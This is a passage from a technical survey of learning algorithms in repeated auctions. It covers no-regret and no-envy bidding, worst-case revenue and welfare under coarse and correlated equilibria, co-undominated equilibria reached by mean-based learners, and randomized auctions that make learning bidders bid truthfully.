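Giving up equilibrium therefore lowers the welfare guarantee in a single-item auction from 86% to 63% for independent values and from 100% to 63% for known ones. It does not lower the guarantee in simultaneous auctions with XOS values, because Nash equilibria there can be just as bad. Jin and Lu show that for some independent value distributions, even the best Bayes-Nash equilibrium of a single-item auction achieves only about 86% of the optimal welfare, whereas a fully efficient correlated equilibrium always exists. The 86% figure therefore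 does not depend on bidders settling on a bad equilibrium when a better Bayes-Nash equilibrium is available.

### When low regret is too hard to achieve

The main objection is the computation that exponential weights requires in each round of simultaneous auctions, where the theory otherwise looks strongest. The algorithm has to keep a score for every possible combination of bids, and with 50 items and just two possible bids on each, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. The amount of data needed is manageable, because the regret bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of combinations. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, fewer than 90,000 rounds would bring regret per round down to 0.04.

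In *Learning in Auctions*, Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015) studied a bidder in repeated simultaneous second-price auctions who wants only one item and values all items equally. They proved that no polynomial-time learning algorithm can guarantee that this bidder's regret vanishes at a polynomial rate, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized algorithm. This holds even if rivals' bids come from a fixed distribution, and whether or not the bidder may overbid. The proof technique extends to first-price auctions.

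The difficulty comes from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. Suppose a bidder who values an item at 48 looks back over six rounds in which each of four items cost either 1 or 576.

| Item | Rounds in which it cost 1 |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 2, 3, 4 |
| D | 1, 2, 5 |

A bid of 2 on an item wins it whenever it is cheap. Missing a round would lose the bidder a value of 48, so it wants a set of items that includes a cheap one in every round. It also pays for each extra item it wins, so it wants the smallest such set. Bidding on A and B wins exactly one item per round and costs 6 in total. Bidding on B, C and D also wins in every round but costs 9. The best set is easy to find with four items, but with many items finding it is as hard as set cover, and even approximating it is hard.

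This shows that it is hard to find the best fixed bids for a known list of past prices. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis show that achieving low regret is also hard, even though a learner can change its bids and never has to name the best ones. They feed the learner prices drawn at random from the list. With low regret, it must earn almost as much as the best fixed bids. It can't earn noticeably more, because it must bid before seeing each new draw. Its average earnings are therefore close to what the best bids would earn, which is hard to compute. The same argument applies in any learning problem where it is hard to approximate the value of the best reply to a list of past observations.

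The welfare theorem still holds whenever bidders have low regret, and real prices may be much easier to learn than prices that encode set-cover problems. But in simultaneous auctions with many items, we can no longer justify assuming low regret on the grounds that a simple algorithm always achieves it.

A designer could respond by giving bidders fewer options. Roughgarden and colleagues describe a multi-item auction where each bidder submits a single number, which makes learning easy. But its guarantee shrinks with the logarithm of the number of items, and a large class of auctions can't improve on this.

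### No-envy learning

Daskalakis and Syrgkanis preferred to keep the auction and weaken the assumption about learning. They compare a bidder with someone who buys the same bundle in every round at the going prices. A bidder has no envy if, as the number of rounds grows,

average utility ≥ max over bundles S of [v(S) − total average price of the items in S] − ε,

with ε going to zero. The price of an item is the highest rival bid on it. The idea comes from Walrasian equilibrium, in which nobody prefers a different bundle at current prices.

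In simultaneous second-price auctions, no regret implies no envy, because a bidder could buy any fixed bundle in every round by bidding an enormous amount on its items and 0 on the rest. The converse is false, which makes no envy quite a weak standard for sensible bidding. A moderate fixed bid wins an item only when it is cheap, while a fixed bundle includes the item at any price. In the set-cover example, each item costs 288.5 on average, so the best fixed bundle is the empty one. A bidder who never bids therefore has no envy, but does have regret, because bidding on A and B would have earned 47 per round.

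It still preserves the welfare guarantee, because the proof only ever compares each bidder's utility with the profit from buying its efficient bundle. Adding up over all n bidders gives

total utility ≥ maximum welfare − total of the winning bids − nε.

As in the earlier second-price proofs, if nobody overbids, welfare is therefore at least half the maximum, less nε/2. Without overbidding, prices are high only when someone else values the items highly, so a bidder who stays out because of high prices does little harm to welfare.

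Daskalakis and Syrgkanis give an efficient no-envy algorithm for XOS values, which include submodular ones. It needs fast answers to two kinds of question: which bundle is best at given prices, and which list gives a bundle its value. In each round, the bidder does the following:

1. It adds one set of random, made-up prices to the record of past prices.
2. It finds the bundle that would have been best at the resulting average prices.
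3. It looks up the list that gives this bundle its value, then bids the listed amount on each item in the bundle and 0 on everything else.

The made-up prices stop the bidder's choice from reacting too sharply to the latest round. Bidding the listed amounts always satisfies strong no overbidding. It also earns at least as much as buying the whole bundle, because the bidder loses only items that cost at least their listed value.

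For m items, the proven error after T rounds is of order m²(D + H)/√T, where D is the highest possible price and H the highest value of any bundle. With ten items and D = H = 1, the error falls to 0.01 only after roughly 400 million rounds, ignoring the constant. That many rounds might be acceptable in online advertising but not in most other markets.

The first kind of question can be hard to answer, so Daskalakis and Syrgkanis give another algorithm that doesn't require such answers. It works for coverage values, a subclass of submodular values in which each item meets some of the bidder's needs and a bundle is worth the total value of the needs it meets. The algorithm secures only 1 − 1/e of each bundle's value in the no-envy comparison, so the welfare guarantee drops from 50% to about 32%.

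The welfare guarantee is stronger in first-price auctions. The XOS algorithm also secures 1 − 1/e of each bundle's value, less its price, but the revenue terms cancel as in the original proof. The full 63% guarantee therefore still holds when bidders use this algorithm, which they can feasibly run, and it requires no assumption about overbidding.

### Is equilibrium easier to compute?

In a single-item auction, low regret is easier to achieve than equilibrium. The earlier hardness result for Bayes-Nash equilibria with differing beliefs, in *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions*, applies even when there are only a few possible bids and the value distributions are simple. Finding an exact equilibrium is complete for FIXP, a class of fixed-point problems whose solutions may be irrational. The problem is hard because of the number of bidders. A learner avoids this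 difficulty because it needs only the highest rival bid in each round and one score for each of its own possible bids.

Daskalakis and Syrgkanis cite a proof by Cai and Papadimitriou that finding a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in simultaneous second-price auctions with private values is PP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. Even finding a coarse correlated equilibrium in these auctions is NP-hard, so bidders who draw new values each round can't avoid this difficulty by learning.

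With known submodular values, by contrast, an efficient algorithm can find a pure Nash equilibrium of simultaneous second-price auctions, although no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee low regret. The equilibrium algorithm takes everyone's values as input and chooses all the bids together. A learning bidder knows only its own values and past prices, and its regret guarantee must hold whatever its rivals do.

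## What coarse and correlated equilibria guarantee for a single item

With a single item and known values, we can work out exactly how much the guarantees weaken when we assume low regret instead of equilibrium. In this setting, every Nash equilibrium of the first-price auction gives the item to a bidder with the highest value, at a price no lower than the second-highest value. In their paper on correlated and coarse equilibria, Feldman and colleagues prove that both guarantees still hold if bidders have no swap regret, but neither holds if bidders merely have no regret.

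### Correlated equilibria are as good as Nash equilibria

Let v₁ and v₂ be the two highest values. The proof first shows that the price in a correlated equilibrium never falls below v₂. Suppose it sometimes does. Let p* be the lowest price that occurs, and let p be slightly higher.

1. Let δ be the probability that the price is p or less. The two bidders with the highest values can't both win more than half of these cheap sales, so one of them wins with probability at most δ/2.
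2. Let that bidder follow the mediator's recommendations with one exception. Whenever the recommended bid is p or less, it bids slightly more than p.
3. It now wins all the cheap sales. The extra wins have a probability of at least δ/2, and each earns at least v₂ − p, less a negligible amount.
4. It pays more for the cheap sales that it was already winning, but only by about p − p* at most, because nobody ever wins below p*. These sales have a probability of at most δ/2.

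The change is profitable if v₂ − p is greater than p − p*, which holds when p is below the midpoint between p* and v₂. For example, if v₂ is 1 and the lowest price p* is 0.4, we can take p = 0.5. Each extra win then earns about 0.5 or more, and each old win costs at most about 0.1 more. In a correlated equilibrium, no bidder can profit from such a change, so the price is never below v₂.

So only a bidder with the highest value can win. Anyone else who won above their own value would lose money on average and would rather bid 0. That leaves the case where v₁ exceeds v₂ and a bidder with value v₂ sometimes wins at exactly v₂. The top bidder could then bid slightly above v₂ whenever its recommendation is v₂ or less. This would cost it almost nothing in the sales it already wins and earn it nearly v₁ − v₂ in each sale it now loses.

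Every correlated equilibrium therefore has the same winners and prices as some lottery over pure Nash equilibria. The earlier example, in which Alice and Bob both bid 1 or both bid 1.5 depending on a coin toss, is such a lottery. The theorem allows overbidding. If nobody overbids, the price is always v₂, a result that Feldman and colleagues credit to Dütting, Kesselheim and Tardos.

### Where the proof breaks down

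The bidder in this proof raises only its low bids. A coarse equilibrium rules out only gains from switching to one fixed bid in every round. A fixed bid slightly above p would win the cheap sales but lose all the expensive ones, and a high fixed bid would overpay for the cheap ones. Cheap sales can therefore persist if they are rare enough.

Feldman and colleagues give an example in which Alice values the item at 1 and Bob values it at 2. The example is easiest to read as a record of 100 rounds, with the loser bidding almost exactly as much as the winner in each round.

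| Rounds | Price | Winner | Winner's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Alice | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | Alice | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Bob | 1.5 |
| 11 | 0.8 | Bob | 1.2 |
| 19 | 0.9 | Bob | 1.1 |
| 63 | 1 | Bob | 1 |

Neither Alice nor Bob has any regret, because no fixed bid would have earned either of them more. Alice earns 3.8 in total. If she had always bid slightly more than 0.1, she would have won four rounds and earned 3.6. A fixed bid just above 0.5 would have earned her 3.5, one just above 0.8 would have earned 3.6, and one just above 0.9 would have earned 3.7. Bob earns 101.6, whereas always bidding 1 would have earned him 100. Any lower fixed bid would have lost him the 63 rounds at price 1.

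Alice wins four rounds that should have gone to Bob, so total welfare is 196 out of a possible 200. Revenue is 90.6, although in a Nash equilibrium it would be at least 100.

Both bidders do have swap regret. Each time Alice bids about 0.5, Bob's bid is about 0.5 too, and a slightly higher bid would win her the item at a profit of 0.5. Making the same correction at 0.8 and 0.9 would have earned her 5.6 more in all. Bob could have earned 7.8 more by raising his bids slightly in the four rounds he lost. (Alice's bids just below 1 are also odd, since a bid just above 0.9 beats the same bids of Bob's for less money, and refinements of coarse equilibrium exclude them for this reason.)

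### What the winning price can look like

To find the worst coarse equilibrium, Feldman and colleagues look at the distribution of the winning price. Let F(x) be the probability that the price is at most x. A bidder with value v who always bid slightly more than x would win at least that often and would earn about (v − x) × F(x) or more. If the bidder's utility in equilibrium is α, this can't exceed α, so

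F(x) ≤ α/(v − x).

This inequality limits how often low prices can occur. The lowest average price that it allows comes from a distribution that meets the limit exactly, for prices from 0 to v − α. The average is then

v − α − α ln(v/α).

The less a bidder earns in equilibrium, the higher prices must be, because if prices were low, the bidder could earn more by changing their bid.

### Revenue can fall to 26%

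Suppose that two bidders both value the item at 1. Their utilities and the revenue R add up to 1, so one of them earns some α that is at most (1 − R)/2. The formula for the lowest average price then gives R ≥ 1 − α + α ln α. Since R is also at most 1 − 2α, it follows that ln α ≤ −1, so α is at most 1/e. If the bidders earn the same amount, R = 1 − 2α, and the lowest possible revenue is

1 − 2/e ≈ 0.264.

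(If they earn different amounts, the bidder who earns less makes the limit on low prices tighter, so revenue is higher.)

An equilibrium with exactly this revenue exists. Both bidders always make the same bid x, drawn from the distribution F(x) = 1/(e(1 − x)) between 0 and 0.632, and each wins half the time at every price. The price is 0 in 37% of rounds. Each bidder earns 1/e, or 0.368, and would earn exactly the same by switching to any fixed bid in that range.

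In every Nash equilibrium of this auction, the price is 1 and the bidders earn nothing. Feldman and colleagues describe the loss of revenue as a kind of implicit collusion that sustains itself. A bidder can't gain by switching to a fixed bid, but one that always bid slightly more than it had planned would win every round and double its profit. Each bidder therefore has an incentive to eliminate swap regret, but if both do, neither earns anything.

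The bound of 26% of v₂ holds for any values and any number of bidders, whether or not they overbid. Extra bidders with lower values can't weaken the bound. If we credit all of their wins to one of the top two bidders, that bidder's utility can only rise, while the gain from any fixed bid depends only on the prices, so it stays the same.

Competition between equally keen bidders helps a great deal. With n bidders who all value the item at v, the same calculation gives an exact minimum of

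(1 − n/eⁿ⁻¹) × v.

This is 59% of v with three bidders, 80% with four and 91% with five. A large gap between the top two values also helps, because the top bidder would rather pay a high price than lose even a few sales. The guaranteed revenue approaches v₂ as v₁/v₂ grows, but the proof requires v₁ to be about three million times v₂ to guarantee 90% of v₂.

### Welfare of 63%, or 81% without overbidding

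The same method gives the exact welfare bounds. Let Carol have the highest value, 1, and earn α. Welfare is at least Carol's utility plus revenue, and the lowest possible revenue is 1 − α + α ln α, so

welfare ≥ 1 + α ln α.

The right-hand side is smallest when α = 1/e, where it equals 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The general proof for low-regret bidders gave the same figure, but we can also use the price distribution to construct a worst case.

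Suppose Dan values the item at 0.01, and he and Carol bid the same random x as in the revenue example. Dan wins when the price is 0, which is 37% of the time, and Carol wins at every other price. She earns 0.632 − 0.264 = 0.368, the same as she would earn with any fixed bid in the range. Dan earns very little, but he can't do better with a fixed bid, because positive prices below 0.01 hardly ever occur. Welfare is 0.636, and it falls towards 0.632 as Dan's value approaches 0. Feldman and colleagues credit the first example with welfare this low to Syrgkanis's 2014 doctoral thesis.

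Dan often bids far more than 0.01 here, up to 0.63, and always loses when he does. If he never overbids, Carol can guarantee herself almost 1 − v by bidding slightly more than his value v. An equilibrium in which she earns only 0.368 therefore requires v to be at least 0.632, and giving the item to Dan then wastes much less. Dan also has more to gain from cheap sales now, which places a second limit on how often they can occur:

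F(x) ≤ β/(v − x),

where β is Dan's utility. Feldman and colleagues minimize welfare subject to both limits. In the worst case, Carol earns exactly 1 − v, and welfare is

1 + α ln(eα/(1 + (e − 1)α)).

Welfare is lowest when α is about 0.274, which makes Dan's value 0.726. Carol wins 32% of the time and pays 0.14 on average, while Dan wins 68% of the time and pays 0.53 on average. Welfare is then 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.726, or about 81% of the maximum. Feldman and colleagues call this bound the price of undominated anarchy. To their knowledge, it was the first sign that ruling out overbidding improves a worst-case guarantee in first-price auctions. The improvement does not extend to simultaneous first-price auctions with XOS values.

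These are the worst cases that low regret allows, not predictions. Two bidders could produce such a record by following a prearranged list of bids and switching to a standard learning algorithm if either began to accumulate regret. Ordinary algorithms that learn independently might never produce a similar record.

### Low prices with private values

Bidders with private values can sometimes collude in the same way. Ahunbay and Bichler (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, study bidders whose values are independent draws from one distribution. Each bidder chooses a strategy for all values, so a fixed alternative may specify a different bid for each one.

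If all bidders use the same smooth strategy in each draw and bid strictly more when their value is higher, the usual Bayes-Nash equilibrium is the only coarse equilibrium. This may fail if bidders with different values can pool (make the same bid), but it still holds if the distribution function is strictly concave, meaning higher values are less likely than lower ones.

Whether a bidder earns more by winning for certain at the equilibrium bid or by sharing the item at a price of 0 depends on the distribution of values. Suppose two bidders each have a value below v with probability v², so high values are more likely. A bidder with value v bids 2v/3 in equilibrium, and would earn only v/3 even if it were certain to win at that price. If both bidders always bid 0 and split the wins equally, it would earn v/2. With a strictly concave distribution, winning for certain at the equilibrium bid is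 better.

Ahunbay and Bichler construct coarse equilibria in which bidders with high values coordinate on low bids. They conclude that low regret alone can't rule out collusion in display-advertising auctions. Even the normal distribution fails strict concavity, and they know of no learning algorithm that considers only strictly increasing strategies. All-pay auctions look safer because their equilibrium stays unique under mild conditions, even if bidders can pool.

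*Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (2026) describes exactly which coarse equilibrium earns the seller the least revenue, allowing for any information bidders might have about values.

### How quickly revenue recovers

The theorem on correlated equilibria describes the long run. After a finite number of rounds, bidders still have some swap regret, and a seller would want to know how much revenue that costs. Ipsen and Skoulakis answer this for auctions in which bids are multiples of 1/k between 0 and 1, ties go to a random top bidder and nobody overbids. In an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium, no replacement rule gains any bidder more than ε on average. They prove that revenue is then at least

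v₂ − 3/k − (a constant) × εk².

The earlier proof extends to this setting, but with a much larger error term. It relied on nobody ever winning below p*, and when some swap regret remains, such wins are only rare. The proof must therefore proceed in stages, first showing that prices below about half of v₂ are rare, then prices below three quarters, then seven eighths, and so on. Each stage can multiply the error by k, and there are about log k stages, so the final error is of order ε × k^(log k), which is quasi-polynomial in k. With k = 100, there are about five stages, and each can multiply the error by 100.

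Ipsen and Skoulakis instead write the problem as a linear program. The unknowns are the probabilities of all combinations of bids, and the objective is to minimize expected revenue. The constraints require that no bidder gain more than ε on average by replacing any one bid b with another bid b′. Every linear program has a dual, which assigns a weight to each constraint, and any valid set of weights gives a lower bound on expected revenue.

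Their weights are all 0 or 1, so the solution amounts to a list of replacements. For the two bidders with the highest values, the list contains every replacement that raises a bid to at most v₂ − 2/k. The key step is to show that, for every possible combination of bids,

revenue + total gain from the listed replacements ≥ v₂ − 3/k.

The total includes only replacements for the bids actually made. In an approximate equilibrium, each replacement on the list gains at most ε on average. The list has at most about k² entries, so subtracting εk² gives the theorem.

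For example, suppose that k = 10, both values are 1, and the bids are 0.5 and 0.3. The list includes raising the winning bid to 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, which would lose the winner 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The loser would gain 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2 by bidding at those same levels, 0.25 on average by tying at 0.5, and nothing by bidding 0.4. The net gain over the whole list is 0.55. Adding the revenue of 0.5 gives 1.05, which is above the required 0.7. When the price is low, the profits the loser misses more than make up for the missing revenue.

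The best general algorithm has total swap regret of order √(kT) after T rounds, so ε is of order √(k/T). For the loss from swap regret to fall to some target η, the bound therefore requires

T of order k⁵/η²,

apart from logarithmic factors. The earlier argument required k^(log k)/η². The new bound is still large. With k = 10 and a target of 0.1, it comes to about 10 million rounds if we ignore constants, or under three hours for an auction that runs every millisecond. But the grid is so coarse that the guarantee is only v₂ − 0.4. With k = 100 and a target of 0.01, the guarantee improves to v₂ − 0.04, but the bound comes to 10¹⁴ rounds, or more than 3,000 years.

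These times are probably far too pessimistic. Ipsen and Skoulakis report that if all n bidders use certain faster algorithms, the number of rounds drops to order k²n/η. For three bidders on the finer grid, that is about 3 million rounds, or less than an hour. They also simulated the general algorithm with three bidders whose values were 1, v₂ and 0. For each of the five v₂ they tested, average revenue with k = 10 rose above v₂ − 0.1 much sooner than the theory guarantees. Finer grids raised revenue but took longer.

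The worst example Ipsen and Skoulakis found loses only about ε/2, apart from the effect of the grid. In it, two bidders with value 1 both bid 1, except that with probability ε they make the same randomly chosen lower bid. Ipsen and Skoulakis conjecture that the true loss is of order ε, without the factor of k². If so, order k/η² rounds would be enough, and the time needed would fall from 3,000 years to about 17 minutes.

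## Bids undominated against the bids rivals actually use

Two bidders who value an item equally can both have low regret in a first-price auction even when revenue is as low as 26% of the item's value. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) explain why many standard learning algorithms can't settle into such play. They combine dominance with learning by testing each bid only against the bids that the rival actually uses.

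### The definition

Take a coarse correlated equilibrium between two bidders who choose from finitely many bids. Let A be the set of bids that the first bidder uses with positive probability, and B the set that the second uses. A bid i in A is weakly dominated in B if there is some other bid i′ such that

u(i′, j) ≥ u(i, j) for every j in B, and u(i′, j) > u(i, j) for at least one j in B.

The alternative i′ can be any bid the auction allows, whether or not the bidder uses it. The equilibrium is co-undominated if no bid in A is weakly dominated in B and no bid in B is weakly dominated in A.

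Every Nash equilibrium passes this test. The bidders randomize independently, so every bid in B is possible whatever the first bidder does. If i′ weakly dominated i against B, it would therefore earn strictly more than i on average. Correlated equilibria can fail the test. In the earlier coin-toss example, Alice has value 1, Bob has value 2, and they both bid 1 or both bid 1.5. Alice would win at a loss if she bid 1.5 while Bob bid 1. The coin prevents this, but the test for dominance includes every bid Bob uses, regardless of the coin, so 1 weakly dominates 1.5 for Alice against those bids.

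In Kolumbus and Nisan's auctions, values and bids are multiples of a small step ε, ties are broken at random among the highest bidders, and nobody bids above their value.

### A coarse equilibrium that fails the test

Suppose that two bidders both value the item at 1 and bid in whole cents in a first-price auction. A quarter of the time they both bid 0, and they both bid 0.46, both bid 0.64 and both bid 0.73 equally often. Average revenue is

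(0 + 0.46 + 0.64 + 0.73)/4 = 0.4575.

The bidders share the remaining 0.5425, so each earns 0.27125 per round. The best fixed alternatives are one cent above the bids in use:

| Fixed bid | Share of rounds won | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1/4 | 0.2475 |
| 0.47 | 1/2 | 0.265 |
| 0.65 | 3/4 | 0.2625 |
| 0.74 | all | 0.26 |

None of them earns 0.27125, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, although the price in any Nash equilibrium would be close to 1.

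When the rival bids 0, a bid of 0 earns 0.5 on average and a bid of 0.01 earns 0.99. When the rival bids 0.46 or more, both bids lose and earn nothing. So 0.01 weakly dominates 0 against the bids the rival uses, and the equilibrium is not co-undominated. This does not show up in regret, because regret measures only the gain from bidding 0.01 in every round.

The other three bids are undominated. For example, 0.47 does better than 0.46 when the rival bids 0.46, but it costs a cent more when the rival bids 0, so it does not dominate 0.46. If both bidders stop bidding 0, the lowest bid in use is 0.46, and 0.47 then dominates it, just as 0.01 dominated 0.

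### Why learners drop such bids

Mean-based learning rules rarely use a bid whose past average payoff is clearly below another's. Let σ(i) be the total that bid i would have earned in the rounds so far. A rule for T rounds is mean-based if it uses bid i with probability at most γ whenever

σ(i) < σ(j) − γT for some other bid j,

where γ goes to zero as T grows. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) credits the definition to Braverman and colleagues, who introduced it in 2018 to study how a seller could exploit such a bidder. (The seller starts with low prices to encourage high bids, then raises the prices.)

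Exponential weights is mean-based, because it chooses each bid with probability proportional to e^(ησ), where η is the learning rate. "Follow the perturbed leader" is also mean-based. It adds random noise to each bid's past total and picks the bid with the highest result. Online gradient ascent is not mean-based, as *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* notes, so the next result doesn't apply to it.

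Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based bidders have vanishing regret and their play converges to a distribution p, then p is a co-undominated equilibrium. This lemma holds for any finite two-player game. Play "converges" if the share of rounds so far in which each pair of bids occurred gets close to p early on and stays close until the last round. The bidders may still keep changing their bids.

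Since regret vanishes, p must be a coarse correlated equilibrium. To show that p is also co-undominated, suppose it is not, so that the first bidder keeps using some bid i that another bid i′ weakly dominates against the rival's bids in p.

1. There is some rival bid against which i′ earns δ more than i. The rival makes this bid with some probability q > 0.
2. Against the rival's other bids in p, i′ does at least as well as i. The rival may occasionally make bids outside p, but too rarely to matter once the record is close to p.
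3. So after t rounds, i′ leads i by about qδt in total past payoff.
4. Since γ is tiny when T is large, this lead exceeds γT after a small fraction of the rounds. From then on, the bidder uses i with probability at most γ.
5. The share of rounds with bid i therefore falls towards zero. But i has positive probability in p, so the record can't have converged to p.

In the four-bid example, bidding 0.01 earns 0.49 more than bidding 0 in a quarter of the rounds, so its lead in total payoff grows by about 0.12 per round on average. Suppose the bidders use exponential weights for 10,000 rounds, with 101 possible bids and η = 0.021. If they somehow kept to the four shared bids for 1,000 rounds, each would then be about 13 times as likely to bid 0.01 as 0. After 3,000 rounds, the ratio would be in the thousands.

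A low-regret algorithm that isn't mean-based can keep bidding 0. For example, two bidders could follow a prearranged list of the four shared bids, as described earlier, without ever accumulating regret. The lemma excludes these bidders because each ignores the better record of 0.01 as long as its rival follows the list.

### First-price auctions end near the second-highest value

The argument against a shared bid of 0 applies to any low price. Let v be the higher value and w the lower, with w above 2ε, and compare the two bidders' lowest bids in a co-undominated equilibrium.

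Suppose first that they have the same lowest bid b. This bid can only ever win by tying with the rival's b, so it earns (v − b)/2 in that case and nothing otherwise. Bidding b + ε would earn v − b − ε in the same case and would never do worse. It therefore dominates b whenever

v − b − ε > (v − b)/2,

that is, whenever b is more than two steps below v. The same holds for the other bidder with w in place of v.

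If the two bidders' lowest bids differ, the lower one always loses and earns nothing, so it can survive only if no other bid could ever make that bidder a profit. When v exceeds w, the lower one can't belong to the high-value bidder, who could earn a profit by bidding w. If it belongs to the low-value bidder, the high-value bidder must never bid below w − 2ε, because otherwise the low-value bidder could sometimes win at a profit by bidding w − 2ε.

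The high-value bidder therefore always bids at least w − 2ε. It never bids above w + ε, because that bid is already enough to beat a rival who doesn't overbid. If the values are 1 and 0.5 and bids are in cents, the price is always between 0.48 and 0.51. If both values are 1, by a similar argument, the price is between 0.98 and 1.

Efficiency follows from low regret. The high-value bidder could earn v − w − ε in every round by always bidding w + ε. It never earns more than v − w + 2ε in a round, so it can lose at most a fraction

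3ε/(v − w + 2ε)

of the rounds. With values of 1 and 0.5 and bids in cents, this is less than 6%, and it shrinks with the step size.

So mean-based bidders whose play converges reach almost the same outcome as a second-price auction with truthful bids. Ipsen and Skoulakis obtain a similar revenue guarantee for bidders with low swap regret, without assuming that play converges. Kolumbus and Nisan do assume convergence, but their result covers simpler algorithms that aren't designed to eliminate swap regret. In their simulations with exponential weights, multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader, the bidder with value 1 learned to beat the one with value 0.5 at a price of about 0.5. When both values were 1, multiplicative-weights learners also approached the predicted price, but very slowly.

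The low-revenue coarse equilibria that Feldman and colleagues constructed fail the test. In the worst one for revenue, both bidders bid 0 in 37% of rounds, and a slightly higher bid dominates 0 in the same way as in the four-bid example. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) say in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* that they know of no natural process that reaches any of these equilibria.

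The test also matters when the seller sets a reserve price. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) shows that a first-price auction can have coarse equilibria in which the item goes unsold 37% of the time, even though the reserve is below the highest value. This can't happen in a co-undominated equilibrium. The item goes unsold only if both bidders bid below the reserve. If that sometimes happens, the high-value bidder could sometimes win at a profit by bidding the reserve, while a bid below it never earns anything. Once such equilibria are excluded, a reserve at half the highest value raises the welfare guarantee from 63% to 82%.

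### Second-price auctions can settle on a low price

In a second-price auction, a co-undominated equilibrium guarantees that the bidder with the highest value wins, but not that the seller earns any revenue. In the earlier example, Carol's value is 1 and Dan's is 0.5. Dan never bids above 0.5, so a bid of 0.51 always wins for Carol, and she pays Dan's bid. If another of her bids sometimes loses or ties, 0.51 does better in those cases and never does worse. So Carol wins every round of a co-undominated equilibrium.

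This assumes that nobody overbids. The equilibrium in which Dan bids 10 and Carol bids 0 is also co-undominated, because neither bidder could do better against the other's single bid.

Even without overbidding, the price can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If Carol always bids 1 and Dan always bids 0, each is playing a best reply to the other and the seller earns nothing. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated this auction with multiplicative-weights learners. Carol learned to win every round, but she paid only 0.27 on average, just over half of Dan's value. The exponential-weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithms produced similar averages. A user with a value of 0.4 could therefore profit by reporting a value of 1 to their own bidding software.

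### Why the loser stops learning

Dan's algorithm responds to past payoffs, but it does not settle on his weakly dominant bid, 0.5, because Carol learns first. Once she always bids above 0.5, every bid Dan can make loses, so his algorithm gets no further evidence for preferring one to another.

In the proof for exponential weights, the algorithm multiplies each bid's weight by e^(ηu) every round, where u is what the bid would have earned. Suppose both bidders start with equal weights on every whole-cent bid from 0 up to their values.

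1. No bid ever earns Dan more than 0.5 does, so the probability of this bid never falls below its initial 1/51.
2. Whenever Dan bids 0.5, every bid of Carol's above 0.5 would earn her 0.5, and every bid below it would earn nothing. Her low bids therefore lose weight steadily, and over the whole run she makes them in only about 1/η rounds, up to a constant factor.
3. Dan's weights change only in those rounds. Each one changes the ratio between two of his weights by a factor of at most e^(η/2).
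4. About 1/η such changes multiply to a constant, however many rounds follow.

Dan's bid of 0 thus keeps a positive probability forever. His higher bids gain some weight early on because they would have won more often while Carol was still experimenting, which is why the average price was 0.27 instead of the 0.25 that evenly spread bids would produce. Carol's bids end up spread evenly between 0.51 and 1, since they all win at the same price.

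Dan has almost no regret, because in nearly every round no bid up to 0.5 would have won. If bidding his value earned him even a small amount, he would learn to bid it.

In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) prove that whether the loser learns to bid its value depends on the bidders' relative learning rates. If the loser's rate is of the same order as the winner's or lower, the loser keeps underbidding. If the loser's rate is higher by a factor that grows without limit as T grows, it learns to bid its value before the winner shuts it out. The result holds for a broad class of two-bidder auctions in which truthful bidding is dominant and the outcome isn't random, including second-price auctions with a reserve.

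Changing competition also helps. If values are redrawn every round, the usual loser sometimes faces a weaker rival and learns from those rounds that bidding its value is profitable. The problem arises when the same bidder has the highest value round after round. This may be realistic for online advertising, where Aggarwal and colleagues argue that an advertiser's value can stay stable for a day or a week while many auctions run every second.

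Their remedy is to add some randomness to the auction. One version picks one of the two bidders at random and gives that bidder the item with probability equal to its bid, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a bidder who bids b pays b²/4 on average, its expected utility at value v is

vb/2 − b²/4 = v²/4 − (v − b)²/4.

In this auction, a bidder's expected payoff is highest at b = v, whatever the rival does. Bidding 0 instead of 0.5 would cost Dan about 0.06 per round. If the seller uses this auction with even a small fixed probability, and a second-price auction otherwise, every untruthful bid does strictly worse than the truthful one against every rival bid. Mean-based learners then converge to truthful bidding.

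The randomness lowers revenue because the item sometimes goes to the wrong bidder or to nobody. The total shortfall over T rounds, compared with truthful bidding in a second-price auction, is of order T^(3/4) at best if the seller uses the same auction throughout, but only of order √T if the seller starts with the random auction and switches to a second-price auction at a time fixed in advance. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 3% of the item's maximum value per round in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Bids stay truthful after the switch because the truthful bid already leads in total past payoff, and no other bid can do better in a second-price auction.

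### Undominated and co-undominated bids

Neither avoiding dominated bids nor playing a co-undominated equilibrium implies the other. Dan's bid of 0 is weakly dominated in the usual sense, because a bid of 0.5 would win at a profit if Carol bid 0.2. But against the bids Carol actually uses, all above 0.5, a bid of 0 does as well as any other. A co-undominated equilibrium can therefore contain weakly dominated bids.

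The opposite can happen in a first-price auction. Suppose we move each of the four shared bids in the four-bid example about halfway towards 1, to 0.50, 0.73, 0.82 and 0.87. Each bidder then earns 0.135 on average, and no fixed bid earns more, so this is still a coarse equilibrium. A bid of 0.50 is undominated in the usual sense, because a bidder who bid higher would pay more than necessary against a rival who bids 0, and one who bid lower would do worse against a rival who bids 0.49. But the rival never bids 0 or 0.49, and against the four bids in use, 0.51 dominates 0.50. The original shared bid of 0 doesn't show this, because with random ties 0.01 weakly dominates 0 against all possible bids too.

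This is why the two requirements lead to such different guarantees. In a first-price auction, a very low bid can be undominated simply because a rival could bid even less, but a mean-based learner will keep bidding that low only if the rival actually keeps bidding less. In a second-price auction, learners may never see the evidence they need to learn to bid truthfully.

### Convergence, more bidders and more slots

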